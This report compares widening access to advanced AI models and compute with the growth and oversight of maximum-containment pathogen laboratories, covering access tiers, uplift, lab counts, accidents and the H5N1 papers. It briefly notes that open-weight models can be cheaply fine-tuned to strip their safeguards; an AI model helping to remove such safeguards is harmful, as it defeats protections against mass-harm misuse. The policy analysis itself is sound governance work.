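# Widening Access to Advanced AI Without Spreading Dangerous Capabilities

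## What it means to give access to a laboratory, a model or computing power

Widening access to advanced AI means letting more people, institutions and countries use the most capable AI models, or the computing power used to build and run them. A developer or government can keep the technology with a few closely supervised holders or let it spread to many users with little supervision. Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. The choice is hard because advanced AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps owners fix them but also helps thieves break in.

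Before AI developers faced this choice, governments and universities faced a similar one over who may run laboratories for the deadliest pathogens. The number of these laboratories grew faster than oversight of them, which makes them a natural comparison for AI.

### Maximum-containment laboratories

Laboratories that handle infectious agents work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building features, and a laboratory chooses its level by assessing the risks of the agent and the planned experiments. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's preparedness agency, assigns agents to BSL-3 if they can travel through the air and kill a person who inhales them. Researchers at BSL-3 do all their experiments inside ventilated cabinets or sealed enclosures, and air flows from the corridor into the laboratory so that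 any leak draws air in rather than letting it out.

BSL-4, or maximum containment, is for agents that carry a high risk of spreading through the air in the laboratory and cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment. Drugs can treat tuberculosis, a typical BSL-3 disease. Florida State University's *BSL 4* gives the Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses as examples of BSL-4 agents. A BSL-4 laboratory has every BSL-3 feature, plus a separate building or an isolated zone with its own air supply and exhaust. Staff must also change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and decontaminate everything that leaves. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle the agent only inside a completely enclosed cabinet. In a suit laboratory, they wear full-body suits supplied with clean air.

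Access to a BSL-4 laboratory is permission to enter a particular facility at a known address. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* makes the laboratory supervisor responsible for controlling entry under the institution's policies. The supervisor can see who comes and goes, and can stop letting someone in. The wider system of rules and practices for such work is called biorisk management, which covers preventing accidents (biosafety), theft or deliberate misuse (biosecurity), and harmful uses of the research itself.

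### Training, weights and compute

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program for combining them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

A developer finds the weights by training. The training program feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and the program compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) and the data centres that house them.

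Answering a request is far cheaper, because the weights stay fixed and the program only has to run the tokens through them. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per weight for each token when a model answers, and six when it trains, since training also has to work backwards to find out which weights to nudge. Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights and a training text of roughly 15 trillion tokens:

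- training: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations
- one request of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 405 billion × 1,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ operations

On these figures, the training run costs as much as about 45 billion such requests. A popular service can still eventually spend more on answering requests than it spent on training. But someone who receives the finished weights pays nothing for training.

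Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, the GPUs alone cost about $200,000, before servers, electricity and maintenance. By contrast, small models trained to imitate R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can run on a personal computer. The paper uses this contrast to distinguish what a developer makes available from what people can actually use. A full account of access has to cover both.

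### Six ways to give access to a model

The usual ordering of access forms goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The paper sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels let outsiders study and audit more of the system but reduce the developer's control over it. Staged release is really a timetable for moving towards more open access. In 2019, for instance, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

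Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can make at several of these levels. Counting the gated versions separately and adding hosted fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as its own form, gives six forms of access, roughly ordered by how much control the provider gives up.

| Form of access | Who can watch use | Who can alter the model | Can the provider withdraw access? |
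|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Programming interface (API) | The provider, within the limits of the contract | The provider | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider | The user, on a copy that the provider keeps | Yes, including the altered copy |
| Vetted access | The provider and the user's institution | The provider | Yes |
| Weights for approved holders | The holder | The holder | On paper; copies may survive |
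| Open weights | Whoever runs the machine | Anyone | No |

A developer makes all of these decisions about its own model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points this out about earlier work on release and proposes that regulators run its tiers instead.

Suppose a university group is developing a live vaccine, one made from a weakened form of the virus it protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, identifies live vaccines as an especially clear case of dual use, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The group wants an AI model to summarise the literature, sort through thousands of viral gene sequences, learn from the group's unpublished results and help plan experiments.

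**Hosted chat.** The group types questions into a website. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can record the conversation, filter it or close the account. The group can easily get summaries of the literature, but planning experiments may be harder. Anthropic screens requests to its public model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for risky biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026 and cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%, but virology requests still went to the weaker model. With the next version, requests about life sciences research and development still went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The provider may also check users' identities. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification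 for Claude use* reported that a privacy policy in force from July 2026 lets Anthropic ask users of its personal plans for government identification.

An application programming interface (API) lets the group's own software send requests, so a script can work through the gene sequences overnight. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, called this kind of arrangement "structured access", in which people use and study a system inside a structure meant to prevent misuse. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as the prime example. OpenAI banned uses such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations and cut off offenders. It can also cap the number of requests, a control Solaiman mentions.

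How much the provider sees of a customer's use depends on the contract. Under some business agreements, the provider stores nothing. For its Mythos models, described under vetted access, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes a system that automatically monitors prompts while they stay in the customer's own storage. Cost can also limit access, though subsidies can help. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project.

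**Hosted fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on the user's own examples. The group uploads its records of which virus variants grew poorly, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers can adapt in this way. The group's copy behaves differently from the model other customers use, but the group cannot download it. The provider can inspect the examples, refuse some of them, or delete the copy. The provider also holds the group's unpublished data, and the university's lawyers may object to that.

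**Vetted access.** The provider checks who the users are and why they want access, then gives them a more capable or less restricted model. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for biology. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. For its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among the approved uses, so the group could at last get help with its experiments.

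More people would monitor how the model is used, though. The university must name someone to oversee access and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend the arrangement without a refund. So vetted access doesn't fit the ordering neatly, because the provider relaxes its limits on what the model will do while keeping or even tightening its control over who uses it.

A government can also withdraw hosted access. In June 2026 the United States blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Techzine reported. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A vaccine group in Europe could have lost access to its model even if it had followed every rule.

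**Weights for approved holders.** The provider sends the model's weights to the university under an agreement. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes such gated downloads from non-gated ones, which anyone may take. The research group runs the model on the university's servers, so its data stay there, and it can retrain the model however it likes, including the safeguards. The university can log all of this, but the provider learns only what the university tells it. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical control on downloads because a user can share a screen, a password or the file itself, though she still counts it as a barrier. If the agreement ends, the provider can ask the university to delete the weights but has to trust that it did.

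**Open weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A group doesn't have to apply or explain what it wants the model for. It can fine-tune the model, but others can also fine-tune it to remove the safeguards, which Özcan and colleagues say takes little money or effort. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can publish a new version or change its licence, but the old files still work. If the group pays a hosting company to run the model, that company can monitor its use and close its account, but the group can then run the same weights elsewhere.

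A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so others could in principle rebuild it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for this fuller disclosure. The difference would probably not matter to the vaccine group, which wants to use a model rather than rebuild one. The group might be affected by the lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one.

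### Three ways to give access to compute

Weights are of little use to a group without chips. Compute comes in three forms, which, like the forms of model access, differ in what the supplier can see and take back. A supplier of chips usually sees much less than the provider of a hosted model. With all three, the group can alter any model whose weights it holds, but no others.

A group that rents cloud time opens an account with a cloud company and pays by the hour. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in an earlier protein-design project, the company allowed up to $10,000 per target protein on a cloud platform, or roughly 2,500 hours on an H100. That is about $4 an hour. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it does not ordinarily read the work. It can end the rental at once. The group then loses the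 machines but still has the model's weights if it kept a copy.

In **subsidised public computing**, a government or university consortium runs the machines and gives researchers time on them free or cheaply. The US National AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers work this way. Researchers typically describe their project to win a fixed allocation, so the operator knows the stated purpose, which a commercial cloud company may never ask about. The operator can also set conditions on the work, suspend an account or decline to renew the allocation.

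**Chips owned abroad.** A country whose companies design or make the chips can let foreign buyers own them outright. If the vaccine group's university buys a cluster this way, the university and its own government can monitor what runs on it, and the seller mostly cannot. The exporting country can block the next shipment or withhold repairs and software updates, but the chips already installed keep running. Ownership matters more than location here, because an American cloud company with a data centre overseas can still cut off a customer there. It helps the exporter that chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied and eventually wear out or become outdated.

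### Dangerous capability, uplift and oversight cost

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm. The ability to get a person past steps where they would otherwise have failed may well qualify, but the ability to explain what a virus is does not. Concern centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first.

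Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. For example, if 2 in 100 people would succeed without the model and 5 in 100 with it, the uplift is three percentage points. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Such trials score written plans, so they measure only part of the task.

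Marginal risk is a related idea that applies to a release instead of a person. It is the risk that the release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow, and it depends on both how many people would try to cause harm and how much the model would help each of them.

Oversight cost is the money, time and lost work that go into testing, vetting, monitoring, inspection and enforcement. Some of it appears in budgets, such as the salaries of laboratory inspectors or of the staff who review applications for vetted access, but much of it does not. The vaccine group loses time or work when a researcher spends a week on forms, when approval takes a month, and when a classifier wrongly flags a harmless question as risky and sends it to a weaker model. Staff at a BSL-4 laboratory also spend time on the training they need before they may enter and on the shower they take every time they leave.

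## How maximum-containment laboratories outgrew their oversight, and how far AI resembles them

### Counting the laboratories

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, one run by the Army at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the other by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and newsrooms, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ten more BSL-4 laboratories had since been built, were under construction or were planned (Manuel 2008, *Oversight Without Obstruction*).

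That makes fifteen, but the total includes laboratories that were still planned or under construction. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) collects three American counts from 2007 and 2008. Gronvall and colleagues counted 11, four of them still under construction. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12, with three under construction and two it could not confirm. The GAO counted five. Without the unfinished and unconfirmed laboratories, the first two counts are both seven. So going into 2009 the country probably had five to seven working BSL-4 laboratories, with several more planned or under construction.

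Nobody kept a proper world list of maximum-containment laboratories until 2021, when Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University launched a public map called Global BioLabs. George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021) put the number at nearly 60 (the exact figure was 59), in 23 countries. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) counted 69 in 27 countries by the start of 2023. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned, though people often quote the 69 as if all of them were running. The increase of ten in under two years is probably mostly announced laboratories, since nine countries had announced 12 new ones after the pandemic began.

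Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories*, reported a much higher number, 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. Garbuglia and colleagues compare this with the Global BioLabs count of 69 and a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 43. They call the discrepancies considerable but don't explain them.

Europe accounts for more than half of the 41-laboratory gap between the two totals. Muluneh's team placed 46% of its laboratories, or about 51, in the WHO's European Region, while Global BioLabs lists 26 in Europe. The WHO region also includes Turkey and Central Asia, but this can hardly explain a difference of about 25 laboratories. A more likely explanation is that the two counts use different units. According to *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, the eight recognised BSL-4 facilities in the European Union in 2013 contained at least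 20 separate subunits. Counting subunits therefore gives more than twice as many laboratories as counting facilities.

Differences in checking may also help explain why the counts differ. The Global BioLabs team started from older lists, searched institutional websites, wrote to the laboratories and had outside experts review the result. It also required each laboratory to meet the WHO's criteria, because countries define maximum containment differently. Muluneh belongs to a group at the University of New South Wales that has also mapped veterinary laboratories. In that project, *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues (2025) used search terms such as "ABSL-4" and took the coordinates from Google Maps. If the group found its BSL-4 laboratories in a similar way, it would have included places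 that merely describe themselves as BSL-4. That is a guess based on a sister project, though, and the higher count could also be the more complete one.

The counts are worse for BSL-3 laboratories, one level below maximum containment. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 of them in 149 countries, nearly half in the United States. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched for laboratories through the papers their scientists publish and found 57 locations worldwide. Such a search would miss a hospital laboratory that diagnoses tuberculosis and never publishes, but a sixtyfold difference is still surprising.

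### Why governments kept building, and what they got for it

The anthrax letters explain when the American boom happened better than they explain which laboratories were built. Anthrax doesn't need a BSL-4 laboratory, because antibiotics can treat it and a vaccine exists, but officials feared an attacker with something worse. Peters (2021) describes how states and private companies sharply increased construction of both BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories after September 2001.

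Natural outbreaks, such as the spread of SARS through Asia in 2003, then led countries to keep building laboratories. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) adds that MERS, Ebola, Zika, H5N1 bird flu, COVID-19 and mpox prompted more high-containment laboratories. Most of the 12 laboratories announced since COVID-19 began are for Asia. India, which already had two, planned four more, and five of the nine countries planning laboratories would be getting their first.

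For such a country, the practical argument for a laboratory is diagnosis, because without one doctors facing a suspicious fever have to send samples abroad and wait. In 2023 Africa had two working BSL-4 laboratories, in Gabon and South Africa, and a third under construction in Côte d'Ivoire, although several of the viruses that need such laboratories first infected people in Africa. The Science for Africa Foundation's *Protect global health security Africa needs more pathogen research labs* argues that the continent needs its own capacity to develop tests and other public health measures. Prestige is probably also a motive, as it is for space programmes, though governments seeking funding will emphasise preparedness. Foreign partners sometimes help. China supported Sierra Leone's first fixed BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency worked with Kazakhstan on a laboratory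 for highly dangerous viruses.

The laboratories have delivered real benefits. The first licensed Ebola vaccine began as research at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which has a BSL-4 laboratory. BSL-4 scientists also help during outbreaks. The South China Morning Post describes how Kurth, a researcher from a Berlin laboratory, spent four weeks of 2014 in Guéckédou, Guinea, testing blood samples for Ebola every day during an epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. Doctors use quick tests to decide who goes into an isolation ward and who can safely go home.

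The benefit of each additional laboratory is less clear. A vaccine protects people who live far from where it was developed, so a few good laboratories can serve many people. The EU's eight facilities in 2013 had about 1,800 square metres of containment space in total, roughly a quarter of a football pitch, and *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* treats keeping them running as more urgent than building others. Sharing expertise can also substitute for building new laboratories. In The Brussels Times' *EU labs bolster rare virus detection amid soaring epidemic risks* (2026), the EU's disease agency credits specialised reference laboratories, which are not necessarily BSL-4, with helping member states prepare to detect Ebola and hantavirus during recent outbreaks.

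### Who checks them

Congress had asked the GAO which federal agencies were responsible for monitoring the new laboratories. The GAO found that no single agency was responsible for tracking the number of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the country, and so nobody was responsible for assessing their combined risk.

The United States did have some rules. After the anthrax letters, Congress tightened the law on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who holds one must register, and staff who handle it must pass a government security check. But the duty to register depends on what a laboratory holds, so one that works with a dangerous but unlisted pathogen can stay off the register. CSET notes that some American laboratories researching BSL-3 pathogens have not registered with the government.

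Elsewhere the gaps are mostly in the oversight of research itself. King's College London found countries strongest on biosafety, weaker on biosecurity, and weakest on overseeing dual-use research, which requires checking before an experiment whether its results could help an attacker. Only one of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories, built or planned, had comprehensive national legislation on dual-use research. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) identifies it as Canada, whose law covers dual-use experiments even without government funding. George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) credits three of 26 countries with national policies on dual-use research, but a policy can be much narrower than a law, for example by applying only to government-funded research.

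The Global BioLabs scorecards rate each country on 48 indicators. On biosafety, Australia and Canada got 18 points out of 20 and Saudi Arabia got one. On biosecurity, the United States and France got all 18 points and Gabon got one. Most planned laboratories are going to countries with fairly low scores for governance and stability. The scorecards record whether a country has the relevant law or standard, so a country can score well even if nobody applies its rules. Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, point out that the scorecards capture neither compliance nor enforcement.

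Conversely, laboratories can be careful even where the law requires little of them. In *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories*, Appelt, Jacob and colleagues (2020) went through a common checklist with 32 laboratories in 18 European countries. The laboratories did particularly well on standard working practices and on handling infectious material. Practice also seemed to vary less among the BSL-4 laboratories than among the BSL-3 ones, which is some reassurance about the highest containment level, at least in Europe.

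Countries disagree about which diseases require maximum containment (BSL-4). Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever is a standard example of a BSL-4 disease, but Garbuglia and colleagues found that recommendations for diagnosing it differ. Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and others recommend BSL-4 conditions, the United States and South Africa allow diagnostic testing at BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Licensing terms also vary. A laboratory may have to renew its licence every year in Canada or the Philippines and every three years in Australia, while England and Germany grant permanent licences.

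No international body has the power to inspect BSL-4 laboratories. An international standard for biorisk management, ISO 35001, has existed since 2019, but most authorities don't require it, and some European countries have no accredited body to audit compliance. Countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories each year, but the treaty has no inspectors. Garbuglia and colleagues suggest an independent body similar in concept to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

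Some of the most worrying experiments take place outside the BSL-4 laboratories that get the most attention. Some BSL-3 laboratories add extra precautions for riskier work and call themselves BSL-3+ or "enhanced". King's College London found 57 of them, 55 in operation. They most often study highly pathogenic bird flu, and scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic flu virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible. Yet no international guidance defines BSL-3+, the treaty declarations don't cover it, and little or no research shows that the extra precautions make the work safe enough.

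The latest American attempt to catch up is still a draft. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, opened a proposed biosafety policy for comment from 19 August to 19 October 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing guidelines on recombinant or synthetic genetic material that date back nearly 50 years with a policy that covers all biohazards, engineered or not. The new policy would also reduce paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen each institution's biosafety review committee. Because NIH is a funder and not a general regulator, the policy would presumably not cover private laboratories that take no NIH money. It also would not, by itself, give any agency the job that the GAO found no agency had in 2007.

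### Accidents, escapes and an insider

The best overview of recent accidents is a 2024 scoping review (a broad survey of published reports) by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe*. According to a summary by Garbuglia and colleagues, the review found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal, and about 69% came from mistakes in procedure. Of the cases where a pathogen escaped its laboratory setting, three-quarters involved pathogens in the risk group typical of BSL-3, and only about one in fifteen involved the highest risk group.

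Those numbers don't show whether BSL-4 laboratories are safe. Far fewer people work in them, so fewer accidents should happen there anyway, and nobody has a reliable figure for hours worked at each level. Most countries also don't require laboratories to report incidents, so the 309 are only those that somebody chose to write up. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* notes that risk assessment needs evidence from accidents and near misses. If a laboratory doesn't report a torn glove, other laboratories can't learn from it.

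SARS escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, after the outbreak had ended. One infection occurred at a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four at a single BSL-3 laboratory in Beijing. In the Singapore case, a sample of West Nile virus had become contaminated with the SARS virus. Investigators there also found problems familiar in overstretched university departments: students without enough training, poor records, too few freezers and trouble with the air filters.

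Equipment fails as well. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease leaked from damaged drains at a high-containment site at Pirbright in England, and vehicles carried contaminated mud off the site. Nearby farmers had to have their herds slaughtered. Sims and colleagues trace the largest recent leak to a veterinary pharmaceutical company in Lanzhou, China, rather than a BSL-4 laboratory. In 2019 the bacterium that causes brucellosis drifted out of the facility after staff used expired disinfectant. The city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020.

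Laboratories also lose track of what they have. In 2014 someone found boxes of vials that had sat for decades in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda. The vials dated from 1946 to 1964, and some contained smallpox virus, which officially existed in only two places in the world.

The anthrax letters are a different sort of failure. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, who died in 2008 before any trial. A panel of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' origin, so some doubt remains. If the FBI was right, the attack that set off the building boom came from inside one of the country's two oldest maximum-containment sites, and airlocks could not have prevented it because the sender was authorized to work there. The response to the attack was to train many more people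 to do similar work.

### What adding laboratories does to the total risk

A small risk at each laboratory can add up to a noticeable risk overall. Suppose that each laboratory has a 0.2% chance (an invented figure) of a serious accident each year, and that accidents at different laboratories are independent. Each laboratory then has a 99.8% chance of avoiding one in a given year. The chance that all *n* laboratories do so is 0.998ⁿ, so the chance of at least one serious accident is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

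| Number of laboratories | At least one accident in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 39% |
| 51 (operating in 2023) | 10% | 64% |
| 69 (including planned) | 13% | 75% |
| 110 (Muluneh's count) | 20% | 89% |

The argument over counting seems to matter in practice, because the same assumption gives a yearly risk of 10% or 20% depending on which list one uses.

But the constant rate is doubtful, and the total risk depends most on how the newer laboratories compare with the old ones. If the first 25 each keep a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident and the next 44 are three times as risky, at 0.6%, the yearly chance of an accident somewhere is 27% instead of 13%. If the newer laboratories are a quarter as risky as the old ones, it is 7%.

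New laboratories could be either more or less safe than older ones. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* describes most of the older laboratories as having exceptional safety records, and their staff as small, close-knit groups trained personally by their directors. That kind of training is hard to scale. Experience matters even in simple tasks. In experiments with fluorescent tracers, workers made between one and 26 errors per thousand pipetting steps, depending partly on how practised they were. But new laboratories can have better buildings and can copy procedures that older laboratories took years to work out. China set up a formal programme to train and certify users of its first BSL-4 laboratory. *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019) offers that programme as a reference for national norms.

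The table also counts every laboratory equally, which is cruder than weighting them by size. Tieman and colleagues built a model of pandemic risk in which a country's potential for leaks depends on its total laboratory floor area, adjusted for its biorisk management score, on the assumption that more space means more experiments and so more chances for something to go wrong. About half of BSL-4 laboratories are smaller than 200 square metres, while the one in Wuhan has 3,000, according to King's College London's *Fifty nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens*. By floor area alone, Wuhan's would count for at least fifteen of the small ones. Tieman and colleagues admit that a large laboratory could instead be safer, since it may be able to afford better infrastructure.

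Accidents aren't fully independent either. After one bad leak, other laboratories check their drains, which lowers their risk, while a faulty part from a common supplier could raise the risk at many laboratories at once. Accidents also differ in severity. Ebola spreads mostly through contact with body fluids, so hospitals can usually stop a small outbreak, but an adapted flu virus from a BSL-3+ laboratory might be much harder to contain. The table shows that as the number of laboratories grows, the risk per laboratory must fall just to keep the total risk steady, but it should not be read as a forecast.

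### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The cases so far involved pathogens escaping from a laboratory, but in 2011 the worry was about information getting out. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted to *Nature*.

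In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. It reasoned that a hostile group might follow the method, or a well-meaning laboratory with weaker containment might try it and have an accident, and nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

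Supporters of full publication also had a good case. H5N1 was already circulating and mutating in birds. Health workers sampling poultry needed to know which mutations to look for, and other scientists needed to see the results to check them. Some countries had supplied the virus samples that flu research depends on and would have had reason to resent being denied the findings.

The obvious compromise was to publish a trimmed version of each paper and send the full one to people with a legitimate need, which is more or less what AI companies now call vetted access. The compromise failed on practical grounds. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, and American freedom-of-information and export-control laws made it hard for the government to share the details with only some of them. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay.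 In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to the journal. Both papers were published by the end of June.

Meanwhile, flu researchers had agreed to a 60-day pause in this kind of work that lasted about a year, and in March 2012 the US government issued its first policy for reviewing dual-use research. So the delay did some good. But the review came after the experiments were finished and the manuscripts were in circulation, when the only remaining choice was whether to publish them. A funder asking the same questions before the work began could have changed the experiment or declined to pay for it.

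### Testing the comparison with AI

Each part of the laboratory system has a rough counterpart in AI. Compute, which is housed in data centres, resembles the laboratory facility. Like a BSL-4 laboratory, a large data centre has a fixed location, takes a long time to build and needs specialised equipment from a limited number of suppliers. An authority that wanted to know who could train a frontier model could start by listing data centres, much as Lentzos and Koblentz started by listing laboratories.

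The purpose of a data centre is harder to recognise, however. A visitor can tell from the full-body suits and isolated air supply that people in a maximum-containment laboratory work with deadly pathogens, but racks of GPUs look the same whether they are forecasting the weather or training a model that can find software flaws. Running a model can also cost far less than building a laboratory. Kurth put the cost of building the Berlin laboratory at up to €20 million, roughly a hundred times the price of the GPUs needed to run Llama 3.1 405B. Controlling facilities is therefore a much better way to control the training of models than their use.

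Open model weights resemble a published genome or method because, as with the H5N1 papers, nobody can take them back once they are out. This is a strong reason to put the strictest review before release. That review could come even earlier, before training, just as a funder's questions are more useful before an experiment than after it.

Where AI differs from these laboratories, the differences make misuse easier. Someone with the H5N1 papers still needed a laboratory, live virus, animals and skilled people, and any of these could go wrong or attract attention. A model's weights are closer to a finished product, ready to run on a suitable computer. Someone making a biological weapon would still have to do the physical work, so the model provides only part of what they need. For a cyber attack it may provide nearly everything, because the target, the tools and the attack are all software.

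Hosted access resembles supervised work in a shared laboratory because the owner sets the rules and can end the arrangement. At a BSL-4 laboratory, newcomers learn the principles, practise the procedures and then work alongside a mentor. A company with millions of users can't give each of them a mentor, so automatic classifiers do most of the monitoring. Vetted access is closer to the laboratory model because it requires a named institution and a stated purpose, but it shares the model's main weakness, which is that a dangerous insider can meet both requirements. The Fort Detrick scientist, if the FBI identified the right person, would have passed any reasonable check on institution and purpose.

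A BSL-4 laboratory sterilises waste and washes down suits, but it lets scientists leave with whatever they have learned. The only thing a user takes away from a hosted model is information, so the provider has to inspect what the laboratory lets through freely, and a dangerous answer can look a lot like a useful one.

The biggest difference between AI models and these laboratories is probably how easily models can be copied. The world took decades to reach 51 working BSL-4 laboratories, and each one needed land, money and trained staff. That gave governments time to catch up, even if they didn't use it well. Someone can make many thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon, at almost no cost. The accident table doesn't apply to open weights either, because each new laboratory adds another chance of a leak, whereas most of the risk from open weights arrives with the first public release.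 The ten-thousandth copy adds little risk unless it reaches someone who couldn't have got an earlier one. Even the forgotten smallpox vials were easier to deal with than a released model. Once someone found them, officials could destroy them and know that those vials were gone, but nobody can be sure that a deleted model file has no surviving copies.

Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private. Governments therefore mostly had to supervise themselves, and for twenty years they built laboratories faster than they developed oversight. In AI, private firms lead. They know more about their models than any regulator does, and they earn money from wider access. Both are reasons to expect oversight to lag again. But governments may find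 it easier to be strict with private firms than with their own laboratories. Companies can also change a safeguard on a hosted model within weeks, faster than a laboratory could install new ventilation.

Some lessons from these laboratories still apply to AI despite the differences. One is that focusing on one category can draw attention away from its neighbours. Lentzos and Koblentz sensibly started with BSL-4 because it was the narrowest and clearest group, but bird flu experiments were taking place in BSL-3+ laboratories and the brucellosis leak came from a vaccine producer. Similarly, a rule that applies only to the largest AI models could miss a small one trained specifically on biology. Another lesson is the value of reporting early. After more than forty years of BSL-4 work, there is still no agreed count of laboratories and no reliable accident rate, mainly because nobody had to report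 laboratories or accidents. AI developers could start reporting incidents and near misses now, while they are few enough to agree on what counts.

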